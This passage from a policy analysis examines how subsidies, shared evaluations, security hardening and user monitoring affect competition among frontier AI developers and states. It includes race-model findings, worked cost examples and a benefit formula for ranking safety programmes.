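The subsidy in the model lowers the price of all the developer's computing, and the developer can spend the savings on performance. Computing credits work in much the same way, as does a grant that replaces the developer's own spending. A grant for extra work on a specific safety project should speed up the developer less, but the model doesn't cover that case.

The prize also has a fixed size. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that if better AI is valuable in itself, even a player with no serious competitors may keep spending on performance, and a very large subsidy may not bring near-perfect safety. The players move only once, know everything about one another and can't enter or leave the race. Jensen and colleagues checked that each claim held by solving the model by computer for many combinations of parameters, but they didn't prove the claims mathematically.

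A later model, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), lets the number of firms vary. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) In this model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers risk depends on whether the market is above or below a critical size. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because each then has enough to pursue both safety and speed.

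Adding firms makes the race riskier in this model, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* finds the same in its scenario, where the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. A subsidy that brings another private developer to the frontier is therefore hard to defend on safety grounds, whatever its effect on prices. A public project may be different, since one designed for safety instead of speed could make private developers more cautious, according to UChicago Harris.

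Models differ in their predictions of how competitors react when one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, competitors may either slow down or speed up in response to a small slowdown. With three labs, they slow down if the prize for winning is more than three times what a lab would keep without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that.

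*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI over time, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate. Both firms risk disaster whenever the leading firm's AI is above the threshold. They race when this risk is low and pace themselves when it is high, and at intermediate risk either outcome can last. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but a lower risk of disaster above the threshold favours racing.

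Safety research that raises the threshold could make restraint easier to sustain, while a safeguard that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold may encourage both firms to go further. Even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race in this model, so a funder can't rely on research alone to slow competitors down.

A little experimental evidence supports the worry that a subsidy to the leader makes other developers less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind in a simplified game led players to develop AI unsafely. However, a player who loses a game risks much less than a company that loses its market.

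Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that the advantage of going first can lead firms to release AI too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from competitors' experiments. Public reports on what went wrong at the first company to release would presumably give its competitors more reason to wait.

### Spillovers from evaluations, security and monitoring

Shared tests have the most favourable spillovers, because they don't give any company an advantage if all companies get them at the same time. A developer may learn from some tests how to make its model more capable, but it learns little it can sell from a test of whether a model helps people produce anthrax.

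Tests of unreleased models could also make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities until release, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its competitor can respond. A trusted evaluator could tell each firm roughly how far the other has progressed, but a firm that learns it is behind may start to cut corners.

Security hardening protects a developer's lead as well as the public. A competitor that can no longer steal a model has to build its own or wait for an open one, which slows it down. It may also spend more on its own research. If the developer also keeps secret what the protected model can do, the problem of hidden capabilities gets worse. Giving the same help to all the leading developers would distort competition between them less, but it would still favour them over foreign competitors and newcomers.

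A developer that monitors its users can lose customers to competitors that don't, and harmful users have the strongest reason to leave. Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful sessions a year and its monitor stops 40% of them. If half the harmful users move to an unmonitored competitor, the monitor stops 200 sessions instead of 400.

But a bank that has to pay for an agent's mistakes may prefer a monitored service, much as Tsoy's client firms gain customers by having fewer accidents. There seems to be no public evidence on how many customers monitoring attracts or drives away. The clearest remedy is a minimum standard for every developer, which would also meet Fist and colleagues' criterion of fairness to cautious developers.

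### Safety as a global public good

Countries have the same free-riding problem as companies. Blomquist and colleagues, who include researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and Chinese institutions, compare AI safety with other global public goods, such as a stable climate and disease eradication.

A programme that removes 1% of the $20 billion hazard is worth $200 million to the world, but only $6 million to a country that would bear 3% of the world's losses. That country won't pay $100 million for the programme by itself. Neither will a country that would bear 25% of the losses, because it would gain only $50 million.

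A large country may still pay for a more effective programme. If the programme removed 5% of the hazard, the country that bears a quarter of the losses would gain $250 million and could profitably pay the whole cost. Economists call such actors a *privileged group*, because they benefit from providing a public good whether or not others contribute. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers might provide some AI safety in this way, for instance through standards that mainly serve their own interests. But they warn that these powers could also intensify the race if they act without coordinating.

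*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would take time and money away from safety research and make cooperation between the United States and China much more difficult. Officials might even accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) is more hopeful about cooperation, because neither country can handle the misuse of very advanced AI alone. Their leaders made a modest start in November 2024, when they agreed, without either side giving up any AI capability, that humans and not AI should decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

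Developers can share some kinds of safety work with rivals much more easily than other kinds. The judgements below depend on how much each item would help the recipient build or misuse AI.

| Safety work | Can a country share it with a rival? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from accidents and near misses | Yes, without the details of an attack | Reports may reveal what unreleased models can do |
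| Software for running tests | Mostly | Better measurement also helps a developer improve its models |
| Security standards for model weights | Mostly | They also protect the rival's models from outside scrutiny |
| Secret tests for biological and cyber skills | Share conclusions, but not the tasks | The tasks may describe dangerous methods |
| Methods that make agents more reliable | Doubtful | A reliable agent is more useful for military and criminal work too |

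A country could share the riskier items with allies only. This would make them a *club good*, something many can use at once but members can withhold from others. Non-members may not be excluded for long, however. *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) predicts that breakthroughs made with AI will spread rapidly, including to America's rivals.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* offers an argument for sharing even capability research. In its model, labs that publish every capability finding immediately slow down to the pace they would choose together, because none of them can get ahead. Real labs publish late and keep some findings secret, and either practice would restore part of the race. The model also leaves out foreign rivals who could use the published findings, so it gives a government little reason to publish them all.

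### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Jackson gives countries a selfish reason to fund safety measures that limit the harm from AI accidents, misuse and disruption. He separates the sprint to develop advanced AI from the much longer contest to profit from it. Success in the longer contest depends on the benefit left after subtracting that harm, so a country that handles accidents better could overtake one that got the technology first.

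In his illustration, the runner-up starts later but has 5% lower accident costs. Suppose AI brings each country $100 billion a year, accidents cost the leader $95 billion a year, and the runner-up starts five years later. The leader keeps $5 billion a year, while the runner-up has accident costs of $90.25 billion and keeps $9.75 billion. The runner-up's total gain passes the leader's a little over five years after the runner-up starts. If the leader's accidents cost $102 billion a year instead, the leader loses money every year while the runner-up makes a small profit.

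The result depends on accidents costing nearly as much as AI brings in. If they cost the leader only $10 billion, the runner-up gains an extra $0.5 billion a year and needs about 900 years to catch up. Jackson recognises that in a favourable future resilience would mainly protect profits. His argument therefore supports resilience more as insurance against a bad future than as a general way to win.

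Free-riding is less of a problem with resilience because a country keeps most of the benefit from repairing its own hospital software, so it has less reason to wait for others to act. Countries that never joined the sprint can also buy resilience without paying off huge development costs. Jackson notes that American and Chinese AI strategies both mention managing risk, but neither treats it as a source of national advantage.

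Resilience could also make the race less intense by reducing the benefit of coming first. But a country that expects to cope well with accidents may release AI sooner, just as the developer with the safer product expanded its use by 25%.

### The spillover term

A funder can add these effects to a ranking with

total benefit = added benefit + knowledge spillover − capability spillover + rivalry effect

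The added benefit already accounts for additionality, and the rivalry effect can be negative. The table applies the formula to the three $100 million programmes, using invented ranges for the spillovers.

| Programme | Added benefit | Knowledge | Cost of extra capability | Rivalry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | $200m | $0 | $0 to $20m | $0 to $40m | $180m to $240m |
| Security | $180m | $10m to $30m | $0 | −$60m to $60m | $130m to $270m |
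| Monitoring | $150m | $20m to $40m | $30m to $60m | −$20m to $20m | $90m to $180m |

The knowledge spillover for evaluations is set to zero because their estimated risk reduction is already based on every developer using the shared tests. Adding a spillover would count the same benefit twice.

In these ranges, monitoring can at best tie with evaluations, so a funder choosing between those two doesn't need better estimates. The choice between evaluations and security depends on the rivalry effect of security. Whatever the other values are, security ranks first if that effect is $60 million, and evaluations rank first if it is −$60 million.

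*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* allows a very rough guess at the size of this effect. Of the $100 million for security, $70 million replaces developers' own spending. Suppose one developer saves the whole $70 million and adds it to a $10 billion research budget. Its research then grows by 0.7%, from 50% to 50.35% of its computing power. In the scenario with three labs, this gets the developer through the most dangerous period about a day sooner and raises the total hazard by roughly 0.08%. With the hazard at $20 billion a year, that increase is $16 million a year, less than a tenth of security's added benefit.

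By contrast, a subsidy that created a fourth leading lab would, in the same scenario, raise the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 81%, a proportional rise of 8%. The same rise in the $20 billion hazard would cost $1.6 billion a year, far more than any of the three programmes adds. Funders should therefore worry more about computing subsidies that bring new developers into the race than about modest security grants to existing ones.

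When the sign of the effect on competitors is unknown, the funder can rank the measures twice, once with a plausible positive value and once with a plausible negative one. If the order changes, redesigning the programme may be easier than resolving the economic question. The government could offer the same security help to every leading developer, provide engineers and tested designs instead of cash, and require each company to maintain its own spending. Each of these changes leaves companies less money to speed up the race. An analyst who enters zero for the effect on competitors should state whether it is probably small or unknown.
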